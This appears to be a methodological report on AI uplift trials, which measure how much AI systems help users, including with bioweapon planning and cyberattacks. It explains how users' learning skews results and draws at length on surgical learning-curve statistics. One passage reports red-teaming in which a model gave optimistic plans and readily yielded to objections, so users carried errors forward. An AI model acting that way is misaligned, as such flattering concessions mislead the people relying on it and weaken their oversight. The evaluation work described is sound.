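# Evaluating AI systems when human users keep adapting to them

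## How learning by users changes what a study of AI measures

Many decisions about AI depend on an estimate of how much a system helps the people who use it. Employers want to know how much it improves productivity. Governments and AI developers want to know how much it helps with misuse, such as how far a chatbot would help someone with little training make a biological weapon. Researchers usually make this estimate by giving the system to some people, withholding it from others and comparing how the two groups do. The comparison measures people and the model together, and the people keep changing as they learn what the model can do, how to get it to do it and when to trust it.

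Suppose a laboratory technician who has never used a chatbot joins such a trial in January. The technician types in short questions, gets general answers, and does the task about as well as a colleague with a search engine. By July, after months of everyday use, the same technician pastes in whole protocols, uploads photographs of failed experiments and asks the model to check its own reasoning. A second trial with the same task and model now finds a large benefit. Both trials can be sound, because the technician learned to use the model between them. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar scenario from one of the 16 researchers interviewed, who expected a complete novice to gain little but thought the same person might succeed six months later. This is an expectation, not a measurement, and the January trial alone could not show whether it is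 right.

### Uplift studies and their uses

Uplift is the difference between what people achieve with an AI system and what similar people achieve without it. An uplift study measures this difference, usually through a randomised trial. Paskov and colleagues point out that the name is a little misleading, since some studies find that AI has no effect or makes people perform worse.

In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign participants to use the AI system (the treatment arm) or to work without it, often with ordinary web search (the control arm). With enough participants, the two arms start out alike on average, even in respects that nobody thought to measure, so researchers can attribute a later difference to the AI. Comparing people who chose to use AI with people who did not gives much weaker evidence. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*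 (2026) notes that early adopters tend to be more skilled or more motivated to begin with. But randomisation does not determine how far users have progressed in learning the tool when researchers measure the results.

A study's estimand is the exact quantity it sets out to estimate, including for which users and after how much practice. Trials that appear identical can have different estimands. Commonly, some estimate the effect of being offered an AI system, while others estimate the effect of using it. If half the treatment arm never opens the chatbot, the effect of being offered it may be far smaller than the effect of using it, and the gap may close as people learn what the chatbot is useful for.

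Developers run these studies because a model's quiz scores do not show whether a person could use its knowledge. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a study that gave participants up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. The control group had basic internet resources. The other group also had Anthropic's model, Claude, with its safeguards removed, and wrote plans with substantially fewer critical failures. Anthropic had put stricter protections on one of the models involved, Claude Opus 4, as a precaution because the company could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people who have basic scientific training.

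A later trial tied such a result to a threshold. Anthropic reports in the 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the safety document that accompanies the model) that it asked PhD-level biologists to write a protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each protocol for 18 errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail. Anthropic would have considered the result notable if the group using Mythos Preview had averaged fewer than 1.8 of these errors. That group averaged 4.3, and a group using an older model averaged 6.6. Participants had 16 hours of work within three days, which gave them little time to get better at using the model. Anthropic says in its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 that it may skip uplift trials like this one for models that do not advance the frontier, because the result would be unlikely to change the risk assessment.

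Governments have taken up the method too. The UK's AI Security Institute commissioned a randomised trial with 157 participants on whether AI helps less skilled attackers with hacking tasks. The research organisation RAND ran the trial between September 2025 and January 2026 and reported it in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives uplift studies as an example of the evaluations that providers should run when judging whether a risk is acceptable. Practice lagged for a while, and when Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) surveyed seven developers in July 2025, it listed a trial for only one, Anthropic.

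### Four things that move

The most familiar kind of learning is improvement at the task itself. People who spend eight weeks writing code get better at it, with or without AI. Trial designers call this maturation, and they include a control arm partly to account for it.

AI proficiency is skill at getting good results from an AI system, as distinct from skill at the task itself. It determines how well a user can do elicitation, which means using prompts, tools and follow-up questions to draw out what a model can do. An excellent virologist may be poor at it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) cites researchers who run uplift studies as saying that participants may not realise they can upload pictures of their experiments for troubleshooting help. Many participants use the model less than the researchers expect, and a few rely on it so heavily that they forget they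 can also use the internet.

Studies differ a great deal in how they handle users' learning. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) gave its volunteers only general instructions on using the AI, so its observations reflect whatever each volunteer worked out alone. In an exercise for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic instead paired each of five PhD-level biologists with a dedicated expert in language models, so the biologists did not have to be good at prompting. Graders could not reliably tell the plant-disease specialists' plans from those of the general microbiologists, which suggests that the model made up for much of the missing specialist knowledge when someone skilled was using it. But because every team had a language-model expert, the scores do not show how much of this was due to the expert.

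The model itself can change during a study, sometimes without notice. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues was planning a cybersecurity trial when a model began refusing more requests without a change of name. If an update reaches all participants at once, the comparison between arms may still be fair, but it measures the effect of access to a changing system. If the update reaches some participants earlier than others, people in the treatment arm receive different treatments.

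People can get good results with a model whether they are learning a lot from it or nothing, and only a test without the model can distinguish the two. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) had participants solve logic puzzles unaided, then with AI help available at a randomly set low or high cost, then unaided again. Participants asked for more help when the cost was low, and performance in the middle phase overestimated how well people who had used the AI would later do alone. The study shows that aided performance is a poor measure of unaided performance, but it used a small laboratory task and covered only the short term, so it provides little evidence about what happens in a profession over several years.

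### Both arms learn the task, and one learns the tool

In a hypothetical study with a task scored out of 100, the control arm averages 40 in the first week and the AI arm averages 45, an uplift of 5 points. Both arms then practise for eight weeks. The control arm rises to 55, having gained 15 points from doing the task. The AI arm rises to 75, having gained the same 15 points plus another 15 from learning to work with the model. Uplift is now 20 points, although the model has not changed. A researcher who had no control arm and compared the AI arm with its own first week would report a gain of 30 points, and would credit the AI with the 15 points that both arms gained from practice.

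The split into 15 and 15 holds only if both arms learn the task equally fast, and they may not. People who hand the hard parts to a model get less practice at them. In that case the AI arm might have gained only 5 points of task skill and 25 from the tool, and the scores would look the same. The uplift of 20 points would still correctly measure the effect of access after eight weeks, but it would not show where the points came from.

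Training participants to use AI beforehand reduces the differences between them. But if only the treatment arm is trained, the training may also teach those participants about the task and inflate the result, so McCaslin and colleagues suggest training both arms. Because chatbots are widely available, control participants may also learn to use them outside the study, and some may use them during the study against the rules.

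When the gap between two groups changes over time, the comparison group can account for most of the change. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) reanalyses an experiment by Corbett and Tangen in which a personalised AI dialogue at first outperformed a neutral AI conversation. Two months later the gap had shrunk substantially. Under one standard assumption about missing data, about 62 per cent of the shrinkage corresponded to movement in the neutral group. Other assumptions put the share between 39 and 64 per cent. Both groups had talked to an AI, so the gap was not uplift in the sense used here, but a reader who saw only that it shrank would probably have concluded that the benefit of the personalised version had worn off.

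### Performance now and performance after practice

Readers of uplift studies often confuse how well people do with a model now with how well they will do after long practice. One researcher in the interviews complained that a trial typically measures "how good are people at using AIs for this task right now", while the people making safety decisions want to know what happens if a company launches the model and users then spend a few years getting better at it. These are different estimands, and a precise estimate of one can be a poor estimate of the other.

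If a firm measures a coding assistant's effect on productivity in a one-week pilot, the result is a reasonable guide to whether the tool will help with next month's deadline, but a poor guide to whether a three-year licence is worth buying. *Position* (2026), a paper on why adopting AI does not guarantee a productivity boost, treats the benefit as growing with time since adoption, at a rate that differs from worker to worker. It suggests that people with programming experience learn to use coding agents quickly, while people without it improve steeply at first but more erratically. This is a theoretical model with an illustration, so the firm cannot use it to decide how long to wait. But it implies that a pilot staffed by the firm's best programmers may be misleading about everyone else.

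On misuse, Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that, as of mid-2025, access to leading models gave novices no statistically significant advantage in completing all three core tasks of a laboratory trial. The organisation takes this as some assurance that there was no large effect. The result is useful evidence about novices at that date, but a would-be attacker can practise with a model for months before trying anything, and a developer that publishes a model's weights, the files needed to run it, usually cannot take them back. Performance after practice is therefore the relevant measure when deciding whether to publish weights, though McCaslin and colleagues concede that studies long enough to observe it may not be feasible before a release.

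User learning also affects tests of how well people catch a model's errors. Reviewers of Mythos 5.1 found that the model gave optimistic plans and revised them readily when someone objected. Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught errors more often, while the others carried the errors forward. These observations come from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately probe a model for dangerous behaviour, and not from a controlled comparison, so the users who objected may simply have known more biology. Still, a test of human oversight in the week a company installs a model measures checkers who are new to it. The company also needs to know how many errors they miss a year later, which could be fewer if they learn where the model tends to fail, or more if they stop looking.

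### Which movement threatens which kind of validity

Methodologists classify the ways a study can mislead by the type of validity they threaten. Internal validity is the degree to which a study shows that the AI, and nothing else, caused the difference it found. External validity is the degree to which that finding holds for other people, places and times. Construct validity is the degree to which what a study gave participants and measured matches what its conclusions are about.

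| What moves | Validity most at risk | How the damage happens |
|---|---|---|
| Skill at the task | Internal, mainly in studies without a control arm | Ordinary practice looks like a benefit of AI |
| AI proficiency | External; internal as well if one arm starts out more proficient | The result describes users at one stage of learning |
| The model | Construct; internal if participants get different versions | "The AI" in the conclusion no longer names one system |
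| What people can do without AI | Construct and external | Aided scores pass for human ability, and the no-AI baseline shifts |

A well-run trial therefore remains internally sound even as users become more proficient with AI. The January trial of the technician produced accurate results for January, but they may not hold in July. *Principles and Guidelines* gives reviewers a sentence template for catching claims that extend results too far. In the template, a well-scoped claim names the population, task, kind of access, comparison and study period, and adds that anything beyond them needs more evidence.

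Running every trial for longer would not solve the problem, because the extra months that let participants become proficient also let the developer update the model and let people in the control group start using a chatbot. A task that takes one afternoon mostly avoids those two problems, but its participants have barely started to learn the tool.

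## Learning curves and how surgical researchers fit them

A researcher who cannot run a trial lasting several years can measure how quickly people improve over a few weeks and try to project their later improvement. The usual tool is the learning curve, which plots performance against practice. Psychologists have long disagreed about its shape. Surgical researchers have had to fit learning curves to real surgeons' results, because surgeons keep improving at a new operation while a trial compares it with the old one. In *Assessing the learning curve effect in health technologies*, Ramsay, Wallace and colleagues (2002) say that a good method should estimate the starting level, the rate of improvement and the final level, or plateau.

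### The exponential and the power law

Most of the argument about shape concerns two formulas. The exponential curve is

y(n) = P − (P − S) · exp(−r·n)

Here y is performance after n attempts, S is the starting level, P is the plateau and r is the rate. P − S is the person's total possible gain, and exp(−r·n) is the share of it still to come, which shrinks by the same proportion with every attempt. If r is 0.1, each attempt closes a little under 10 per cent of the remaining gap to the plateau, so the gap halves about every seven attempts.

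The power-law curve has the same three quantities:

y(n) = P − (P − S) · (n + 1)^(−r)

On a power-law curve, the gap shrinks by a fixed proportion each time n + 1 doubles. If r is 0.5, the first attempt closes 29 per cent of the gap. The next two attempts together close 29 per cent of what remains, as do the four after that and the eight after those. Someone on a power-law curve keeps improving noticeably long after someone on an exponential curve has more or less stopped. For measures that fall with practice, such as the length of an operation, S is higher than P and the formulas still work.

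In 1981 the psychologists Newell and Rosenbloom explained the power law by "chunking", in which people learn to recognise a recurring pattern as a single unit. Small patterns come up constantly, so learning them helps at once, but larger combinations come up rarely, so each new one helps less often. Ramsay and colleagues, who found that researchers across many fields cited the power law more than any other shape, recommended it as the standard for judging other curves.

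By then the power law was already in dispute. Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort had argued in 2000 that individual learners follow exponential curves, and that the power law appeared because researchers had averaged many learners together. In *Refining the Law of Practice* (2018), Evans, Brown and colleagues point out that both formulas assume gains shrink steadily from the first attempt, which is sometimes plainly untrue. In a clear majority of the kinds of task they examined, the data favoured a delayed exponential, in which improvement starts slowly. These are laboratory tasks scored by response time, so they are weak evidence about chatbots. But a delay seems plausible for someone who gets little out of a model until discovering, say, that it can read photographs.

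*Position*, the theoretical paper on AI and productivity, uses the exponential form for learning to work with AI. It multiplies the AI's contribution to a worker's output by 1 − exp(−ρτ), where τ is the time since adoption and ρ is the worker's learning rate. With ρ at 0.1 per week, this factor is 0.63 after ten weeks and 0.95 after thirty. The paper assumes this form rather than fitting it to data, and calls for researchers to develop measures and follow organisations through adoption. Because the factor is never negative, the formula cannot represent an early period in which learning to use AI makes people perform worse. And because τ is calendar time, daily and monthly users differ only if the modeller gives them different values of ρ.

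### Why an average can have a shape that nobody has

Suppose two people follow exponential learning curves and start 40 points below the same plateau. In each session, the fast learner closes 80 per cent of the remaining gap and the slow learner closes 10 per cent.

| Sessions completed | Fast learner's gap | Slow learner's gap | Average gap | Fall in the average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 | – |
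| 1 | 8 | 36 | 22 | 45% |
| 2 | 1.6 | 32.4 | 17 | 23% |
| 3 | 0.3 | 29.2 | 14.7 | 13% |

Each person's gap falls by a constant percentage, but the average gap falls by a smaller percentage each time, as it would on a power-law curve. The fast learner produces most of the early improvement and then has little left to gain, so the later part of the average curve almost entirely reflects the slow learner. A researcher who saw only the averages might conclude that everyone's learning was slowing down, although neither person's rate had changed.

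Averaging can also hide sudden jumps. *Statistical assessment of the learning curves of health technologies* (Ramsay, Grant and colleagues, 2001) describes earlier work showing that if individuals each improve in a single step, but at different times, the group average rises smoothly. It also cites a demonstration that averaging straight learning curves with different slopes can produce an exponential curve. In an AI trial, a gradually rising group score could mean that everyone is slowly getting better at prompting, or that a few more people each week discover one useful trick. The two cases require different training, and evaluators need individual records to tell them apart.

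### One pair of curves, four uplifts

In another hypothetical study, participants attempt a task repeatedly, and the percentage who succeed after n practice sessions is

with AI: 60 − 45·exp(−n/10)

without AI: 30 − 5·exp(−n/10)

Subtracting gives an uplift of 30 − 40·exp(−n/10) percentage points.

| When the researcher measures | With AI | Without AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 15 | 25 | −10 |
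| Average over the first ten sessions | 32 | 27 | about +5 |
| After session ten | 43 | 28 | about +15 |
| At the plateau | 60 | 30 | +30 |

These are four different estimands. The uplift at the start describes newcomers on the day they get access. An employer who wants to know what a ten-session pilot will yield in total needs the average, which includes the bad early sessions. The figure after session ten describes people with that much practice, and the plateau figure describes long-term users whose model and tasks have stayed the same. One researcher could truthfully report that AI lowers success by 10 points, and another that it doubles success. A third who tested people after three sessions would find almost no effect, because the two curves cross just before then.

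Ramsay and colleagues describe the same crossover in surgery. An early comparison favours the standard operation but a later one favours the new one, so surgeons argue about when trials should begin.

### Guessing the plateau from three scores

The plateau uplift is the only one of the four that a short study cannot observe, so researchers may be tempted to calculate it. If the learning curve is exponential, three equally spaced scores are enough to calculate a group's plateau. Suppose a group scores 20, 30 and 36. It gains 10 points and then 6, so each gain is 0.6 times the one before, and the next gains will be 3.6, 2.2, 1.3 and so on. The gains add up to 10 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 25 points, which puts the plateau at 20 + 25 = 45.

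If the third score is 37 instead of 36, the ratio becomes 0.7 and the plateau rises to 53. A third score of 38 gives a plateau of 70, and 39 gives 120, which is impossible for a percentage. Only a very large trial can measure success to within a point or two. If 100 participants each make one attempt and the true success rate is 36 per cent, the measured rate has a standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) of almost 5 points. Reducing that to 1 point would take about 2,300 participants.

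The choice of formula matters too, even with perfect measurement. If people score 20, 30 and 34 on their first three attempts, an exponential fitted to those scores levels off at about 37, but a power law levels off at about 47. If the third score is 36 instead, the power law rises without limit. Three early scores can show that people are improving, but to find out where they will level off, a researcher has to keep measuring until most of them have nearly stopped improving.

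### Splitting, curve fitting and cumulative sums

Surgical researchers long relied on cruder methods. Ramsay and colleagues reviewed 272 studies of learning in health technologies, about half of them on minimally invasive surgery. They found that 60 per cent of the studies split the cases into consecutive blocks and compared the blocks, while only 14 per cent attempted a more formal statistical analysis.

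To show what splitting misses, the team used the first 190 keyhole operations for acid reflux by one consultant in Aberdeen. Dividing the operation times into quarters suggests that learning took 50 cases, because only the first quarter was clearly slower than the others. Dividing them into thirds suggests 70 cases, because only the first third was clearly slower. The method can detect that the surgeon got faster, but its estimate of how long learning took depends on where the researcher divides the cases.

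The team then fitted twelve shapes of curve to the series. The three best gave times within two minutes of each other for the 5th, 30th, 100th and 190th operations, but predictions for the very first operation ranged from 105 to 205 minutes across all twelve. Beyond the data, the fitted exponential levels off at 77 minutes, while the fitted power law, which in this version has a plateau of zero, would fall to about 60 minutes by the thousandth operation. The two fit the 190 operations about equally well, so the data give little reason to prefer either forecast.

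Operation time is easy to analyse, but a faster operation is not necessarily a better one. To track successes and failures, surgical researchers often use a cumulative-sum chart, or cusum. They set an acceptable failure rate, say 10 per cent, and keep a running total, adding 0.9 for each failure and subtracting 0.1 for each success. On average, the line stays level if the operator fails 10 per cent of the time, climbs if the operator fails more often and falls if the operator fails less often.

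In the Aberdeen series, complications occurred during 9 of the first 50 operations, 6 of the next 50, 3 of the next 50 and 2 of the last 40. The running total therefore rose by 4 and then by 1, then fell by 2 in each of the last two groups. Plotted case by case, the line climbed for roughly the first 60 operations, was level from about the 70th to the 100th and then dropped. Complications after the operation showed no trend in the same patients, so whether this surgeon appeared to be learning depended on which outcome the researchers chose.

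A cusum chart shows when results cross a standard. It does not estimate the rate of learning or the plateau, and its turning point can move for reasons unrelated to skill. Lin, Zheng and colleagues (2023), who work for the surgical-robot maker Intuitive Surgical, set out to demonstrate the method's limits in *CUSUM learning curves*. They used records from large groups of surgeons, including 1,094 who performed prostate operations. They computed the charts over each surgeon's first 50 cases and again over the first 100, and compared surgeons who took between 13 and 52 weeks to complete their first 20 cases.

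When the standard is the surgeon's own average, the point where the line turns depends on the length of the series. Suppose operation times fall exponentially from 200 minutes towards 100, at a rate of 1/20 per case. The line turns when the surgeon becomes faster than the average for the series. Over 50 cases, that average is 137 minutes and the line turns at about case 20. Over 100 cases, the same learning curve gives an average of 120 minutes, because the series includes more fast operations, and the line turns at about case 32.

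Case difficulty can also distort a learning curve, because surgeons may take on harder patients as they gain experience and so seem to get worse. The 2026 review *Minimally Invasive Surgical Approaches to Colorectal Cancer* describes risk-adjusted charts, which compare each result with the one expected for a case of that complexity. The same problem could arise with AI if users bring a model harder tasks as they gain confidence.

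### One curve for each surgeon

A hierarchical model, also known as a multilevel model, gives every operator a separate curve and estimates all the curves together. Ramsay and colleagues applied one to 1,481 keyhole gallbladder removals by ten surgeons. They modelled the logarithm of the operation time as

log(time) = a + b · log(case number)

with a different starting value a and learning rate b for each surgeon. The model treats each surgeon's values as departures from an average for surgeons in general. This helps when some people have short records. One surgeon had done 727 of the operations, so the estimate of that surgeon's curve rests mostly on the surgeon's own cases. For a surgeon who had done only 31, the model leans more on the overall pattern, which stops a few unusually difficult patients from making the surgeon look like a slow learner.

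On average the first operation took about 98 minutes, and each doubling of experience shortened the operation by about 7 per cent. The surgeons learned at different rates, but differences between surgeons accounted for only 15 per cent of the variation in operation times. The patient's needs mattered a great deal. Taking an X-ray of the bile ducts during the operation made it about 65 per cent longer, so a few patients in a row who needed one could easily hide a surgeon's improvement.

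Models of this kind depend on an accurate count of experience. Ramsay and colleagues tested this with a trial of keyhole hernia repair, in which 27 surgeons performed 421 operations as part of the trial and another 281 outside it. When the researchers counted only operations inside the trial, the predicted time fell by 20 minutes between the first case and the fiftieth. When they included the outside operations, it fell by about 16. The uncertainty ranges overlapped substantially, but a smaller drop would be expected. A surgeon who does five other operations between two trial cases learns from those too, and leaving them out makes each trial case appear to teach more than it did. An AI trial could exaggerate learning per session in the same way if participants practised with a chatbot at home and researchers counted only the study sessions.

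Surgeons' experience before a trial also matters. A 2025 analysis, *Investigating the presence of surgical learning in the Timing of Primary Surgery*, covered 26 surgeons who repaired cleft palates in 521 infants. Operation times stayed flat for the 24 surgeons who had used the technique before. They fell for the two who had not, levelling off after 30 operations, though that figure is rough because it comes from only two surgeons. Without a record of earlier experience, the analysts could not have separated the two groups.

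Even a substantial trial may have too little data to fit a separate learning curve for each surgeon. In a trial of robotic against standard keyhole surgery for rectal cancer, the analysts tried to model surgeons as learning at different speeds but could not get stable estimates. *Exploring and adjusting for potential learning effects in ROLARR* therefore assumes that every surgeon has the same curve, and lists this as a limitation. Another limitation is that the model does not allow for skill to decline. It also treats 30 operations over three months as equivalent to 30 over three years.

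### Adjusting a trial's result for learning

A fitted curve can serve to correct the result of a trial as well as to describe the people in it. In 2004, Cook, Ramsay and Fayers, in *Statistical evaluation of learning curve effects in surgical trials*, proposed Bayesian hierarchical models for this. An ordinary analysis reports one average effect over whatever experience the operators happened to have. An adjusted analysis makes the effect depend on experience, for instance as

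effect after n attempts = d + g · exp(−r·n)

where d is the effect at the plateau and g is the extra advantage or penalty at the start. In the hypothetical AI study above, d is +30, g is −40 and r is 0.1. The analyst can then report the effect at whatever level of practice a reader cares about.

In a Bayesian analysis, the researcher first states how plausible different values of d, g and r are before seeing the data. The calculation then gives more weight to the values that fit the data better, and produces a range of plausible effects. If many participants have reached the plateau, the range for d will be fairly narrow and the initial assumptions will hardly matter. If the trial was too short for anyone to get near the plateau, the range will be wide and will depend heavily on those assumptions, even after the adjustment.

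Surgeons' own beliefs about learning are one possible source for the initial assumptions. *A Questionnaire Elicitation of Surgeons’ Belief about Learning within a Surgical Trial* reports asking surgeons about these directly. It also describes expertise-based trials, which admit only surgeons who have passed some threshold of experience, as an alternative to statistical adjustment. Setting a threshold and adjusting statistically both require some idea of how long learning takes.

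### Three surgeons and 727 operations

Papachristofi, Jenkins and Sharples (2016), in *Assessment of learning curves in complex surgical interventions*, tried to estimate that. They studied pulmonary endarterectomy, a difficult operation for high blood pressure in the lungs caused by clots. Their data cover all 727 of these operations at the UK's national centre between January 1997 and August 2011, which three surgeons performed. The outcome was death in hospital, which is usually too rare for fitting learning curves but was common enough after this operation to make it worth trying.

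An ordinary exponential curve never becomes completely flat, so it has no point at which learning ends. Papachristofi and colleagues therefore used a two-phase model, in which the risk of death follows an exponential curve up to a break point and is constant afterwards. They estimated the break point along with the rest of the curve. They modelled the logarithm of the odds of death, which keeps every predicted risk between 0 and 100 per cent, and adjusted for the patient's age.

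The researchers compared the exponential with other shapes before choosing it. The exponential and the power law fitted about equally well but implied very different plateaus. For surgeon 1, the risk of death levelled off at 6.7 per cent under the exponential and at roughly one death in 130 million operations under the power law. The figures were 3.5 and 0.02 per cent for surgeon 2, and 1.8 and 0.8 per cent for surgeon 3. The measures of fit could not rule out an absurd plateau, so the researchers relied mainly on medical knowledge and chose the exponential because experts had suggested a final risk of 2 to 5 per cent.

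With the two-phase model, surgeon 3 reached a plateau after about 21 operations and surgeon 2 after about 125. The model failed for surgeon 1, who had stopped performing the operation for four years, apparently lost some skill and had to learn again. The calculation kept producing two different answers, probably one for each period of learning.

The estimates for the other two surgeons are less reliable. For surgeon 2, the estimate depended on the starting value used in the calculation. The researchers settled on 125 partly because it matched the observed deaths, although another check gave about 140. For surgeon 3, the reported 95 per cent confidence interval of 20.1 to 21.9 operations seems far too narrow, since at a risk of 1.8 per cent only two or three deaths would be expected in all the operations after the break. For both surgeons, the two-phase model fitted only slightly better than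 an ordinary exponential.

The contrast between 21 and 125 also does not show that surgeon 3 learned six times as fast as surgeon 2. A more experienced colleague selected more than 50 of surgeon 3's early patients and supervised the training cases, but did this for only surgeon 2's first seven patients. When surgeon 3 joined, surgeon 2 also took over the higher-risk patients. By then the whole hospital had years of practice with the operation, which also helped surgeon 3. *The challenges faced in the design, conduct and analysis* distinguishes a surgeon's personal learning curve from the curve of the technology and the community around it, which improves as people refine the technique.

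Late adopters of AI are in a similar position because they get a better model and colleagues who already know how to use it. If newcomers in 2026 become proficient faster than newcomers did in 2024, they are not necessarily quicker learners. A fixed amount of practice is also hard to interpret. If AI users vary even half as much as the surgeons in the case series did, a trial of people with "twenty hours of practice" will include some whose performance has levelled off and others who have barely begun to improve.

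### What AI studies would have to record

Each of these methods needs a particular kind of record.

| Method | What it can show | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative-sum chart | When a person's results cross a set standard | Every success and failure in order, a standard fixed in advance, and the difficulty of each task |
| Exponential or power-law curve | Start, rate and plateau | A long series for each person, with many attempts after improvement has slowed |
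| Hierarchical model | The typical curve and how much people differ | Ordered attempts from many people, and their practice before and outside the study |
| Bayesian adjustment | The effect of AI at a chosen level of practice | Attempts and prior experience in both arms, and a defensible starting assumption about learning |
| Two-phase model | How many attempts learning takes | Long series that reach the plateau, with dates, so that breaks in practice are visible |

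Few AI studies collect records like these. In Anthropic's trials of bioweapon planning and virus recovery, for example, each participant worked on a single plan or protocol, so there was only one score per person and no curve to fit. Adding a second task is not enough, because if it is easier than the first, the improvement in scores will look like learning.

Prior experience is harder to count with AI than in surgery. The UK's national centre had a record of every pulmonary endarterectomy performed in the country, whereas a volunteer in an AI trial may have had thousands of conversations with several chatbots and remember few of them. It is also unclear which of those conversations should count. Someone who has used a model every day to write emails has practised prompting, but may never have used it to check a laboratory protocol. AI studies do have the advantage that software can log the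 time of every prompt, which makes the order and spacing of attempts during the study easy to record.

Ramsay and colleagues note that statisticians often recommend 20 to 30 operators for a hierarchical model, more than most surgical series can offer. AI trials can easily recruit that many people but tend to get very few attempts from each. In a 2002 review, Ramsay and colleagues identified methods that seem to work better with such data, including latent curve models, which use short series on many individuals to estimate each person's rate of learning, total improvement and plateau. One comparison of these methods used data from 137 members of the US Air Force who each performed an air traffic control task six times. An AI trial could collect similar data by giving a hundred people six comparable tasks each, though six attempts would reveal a plateau only if people learned very fast.

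## Surgical trials that match each treatment to practised operators

Few trials collect enough data to fit a learning curve for each operator. Some surgical researchers therefore deal with learning before a trial starts, by choosing who will perform each operation. They want to avoid having the same surgeons perform both operations when those surgeons know one much better than the other.

### Differential expertise bias

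In a conventional surgical trial, researchers randomly assign each patient to operation A or operation B, and every participating surgeon performs both. But most surgeons mainly use one approach to a given problem. *Need for expertise based randomised controlled trials* (Devereaux, Bhandari and colleagues, 2005) calls the resulting distortion differential expertise bias. In the paper's example, specialists in A treat 70 per cent of the patients in each arm and specialists in B treat the other 30 per cent, which biases the result in favour of A.

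To see how large the bias could be, suppose the two operations are equally good. Each causes complications in 10 per cent of patients when a specialist in that operation performs it, and in 20 per cent when a specialist in the other operation does.

| Share of patients treated by specialists in A, in both arms | Complications after A | Complications after B | Apparent advantage of A |
|---|---|---|---|
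| 50% | 15% | 15% | None |
| 70% | 13% | 17% | 4 points |
| 90% | 11% | 19% | 8 points |

Randomising patients does not prevent this, because the imbalance is among the surgeons. Recruiting more patients only gives a more precise estimate of the same 4 or 8 points.

Devereaux and colleagues looked for conditions that could cause this bias in a trial of two ways to fix a broken shin bone with a metal nail. The surgeon either widens the canal inside the bone first, which is called reaming, or inserts the nail without widening it. Of the 139 surgeons surveyed, 74 replied. In the year before they joined the trial, they had performed a median of 12 operations with reaming and 2 without, although operating without reaming is technically harder. Before the trial, 87 per cent of them thought reaming was better. Surgeons reamed in 40 of the 498 patients assigned to the method without it, but omitted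 reaming in 5 of the 510 assigned to it. The survey shows that the conditions for bias existed, but not how much they changed the result.

Trial organisers often require surgeons to have some experience of both operations being compared. *The challenges faced in the design, conduct and analysis of surgical randomised controlled trials* (Cook, 2009) describes a hernia trial in which surgeons had to have done 10 keyhole repairs and then another 5 under supervision. Devereaux and colleagues doubt that such minimums are enough, because surgeons may go on improving for years. They cite an observational study of 15,427 colon resections, in which death rates were lower for patients whose surgeons had at least five years' experience after residency (specialist training) than for patients whose surgeons were in their first four years. In another, of 5,678 coronary artery operations, patients' death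 rates fell progressively over surgeons' first four years of independent practice. Both studies adjusted for differences in patients' risk.

These studies suggest that learning continues well beyond 15 cases, although some of the improvement could have come from surgeons with poor results no longer performing the operation. Neither study compared two operations, so they do not show that any particular trial's conclusion was wrong. Requiring the same minimum number of cases for both operations can also put the harder one at a disadvantage, because 15 cases might bring a surgeon close to the plateau on an easy operation but leave them far below it on a difficult one.

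### The veterans' hernia trial

The results of one large trial seem to have depended heavily on its surgeons' experience. Neumayer, Giobbie-Hurder and colleagues (2004), in *Open mesh versus laparoscopic mesh repair of inguinal hernia*, randomly assigned 2,164 men at 14 US Veterans Affairs medical centres to open or keyhole repair of a groin hernia. Within two years the hernia came back in 87 of 862 men (10.1 per cent) after keyhole repair and 41 of 834 (4.9 per cent) after open repair. The researchers concluded that open repair was better for hernias that nobody had operated on before.

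However, keyhole repairs by the most experienced surgeons had about the same recurrence rate as open repairs. *Open Surgery Beats Laparoscopy for Most Hernia Repairs* (2004), a Veterans Affairs summary of the trial, gives a keyhole recurrence rate below 5 per cent for surgeons who said they had done more than 250 such repairs, and above 10 per cent for less experienced surgeons. Experience mattered far less in open surgery. A hospital whose keyhole surgeons had all done more than 250 keyhole repairs would have had little reason to expect more recurrences than with open surgery.

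The finding about experience is weaker than the main result because the researchers randomly assigned patients to operations, not to experienced or inexperienced surgeons, and compared the surgeons only after the trial. "Whether it's truly that or something else, we can't say," Neumayer said of the apparent effect in HealthDay's *Traditional Hernia Surgery Tops Laparoscopic Technique*. Surgeons reported their own caseloads, and it is unclear what they counted, since HealthDay refers to keyhole procedures of any type and the official summary refers to keyhole hernia repairs. Age also mattered among inexperienced keyhole surgeons. In *Proficiency of surgeons in inguinal hernia repair*, Neumayer, Gawande and colleagues (2005) found that the odds of recurrence were 1.72 times as high for those aged 45 or over as for younger ones.

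Other trials give some evidence that the veterans' result was unusual. *Laparoscopic surgery for inguinal hernia*, a review, reports pooled recurrence rates of 5.5 per cent after keyhole repair and 2.7 per cent after the Lichtenstein repair, a common open technique. Without the veterans' trial, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Inexperienced surgeons could explain this, but so could other differences between the trials.

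### Sending each patient to a specialist

Devereaux and colleagues propose the expertise-based trial as a remedy. Researchers randomly assign each patient to a surgeon who specialises in A or one who specialises in B, and each surgeon performs only the operation they specialise in. In the hypothetical example above, both arms would have a complication rate of 10 per cent, however many surgeons specialised in each operation.

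The design also makes surgeons' preferences less of a problem. Surgeons always know which operation they are doing, and may take more care over the one they prefer. In an expertise-based trial, the surgeons in each arm probably prefer the operation they are assigned. They also have less reason to switch partway through to one they know better.

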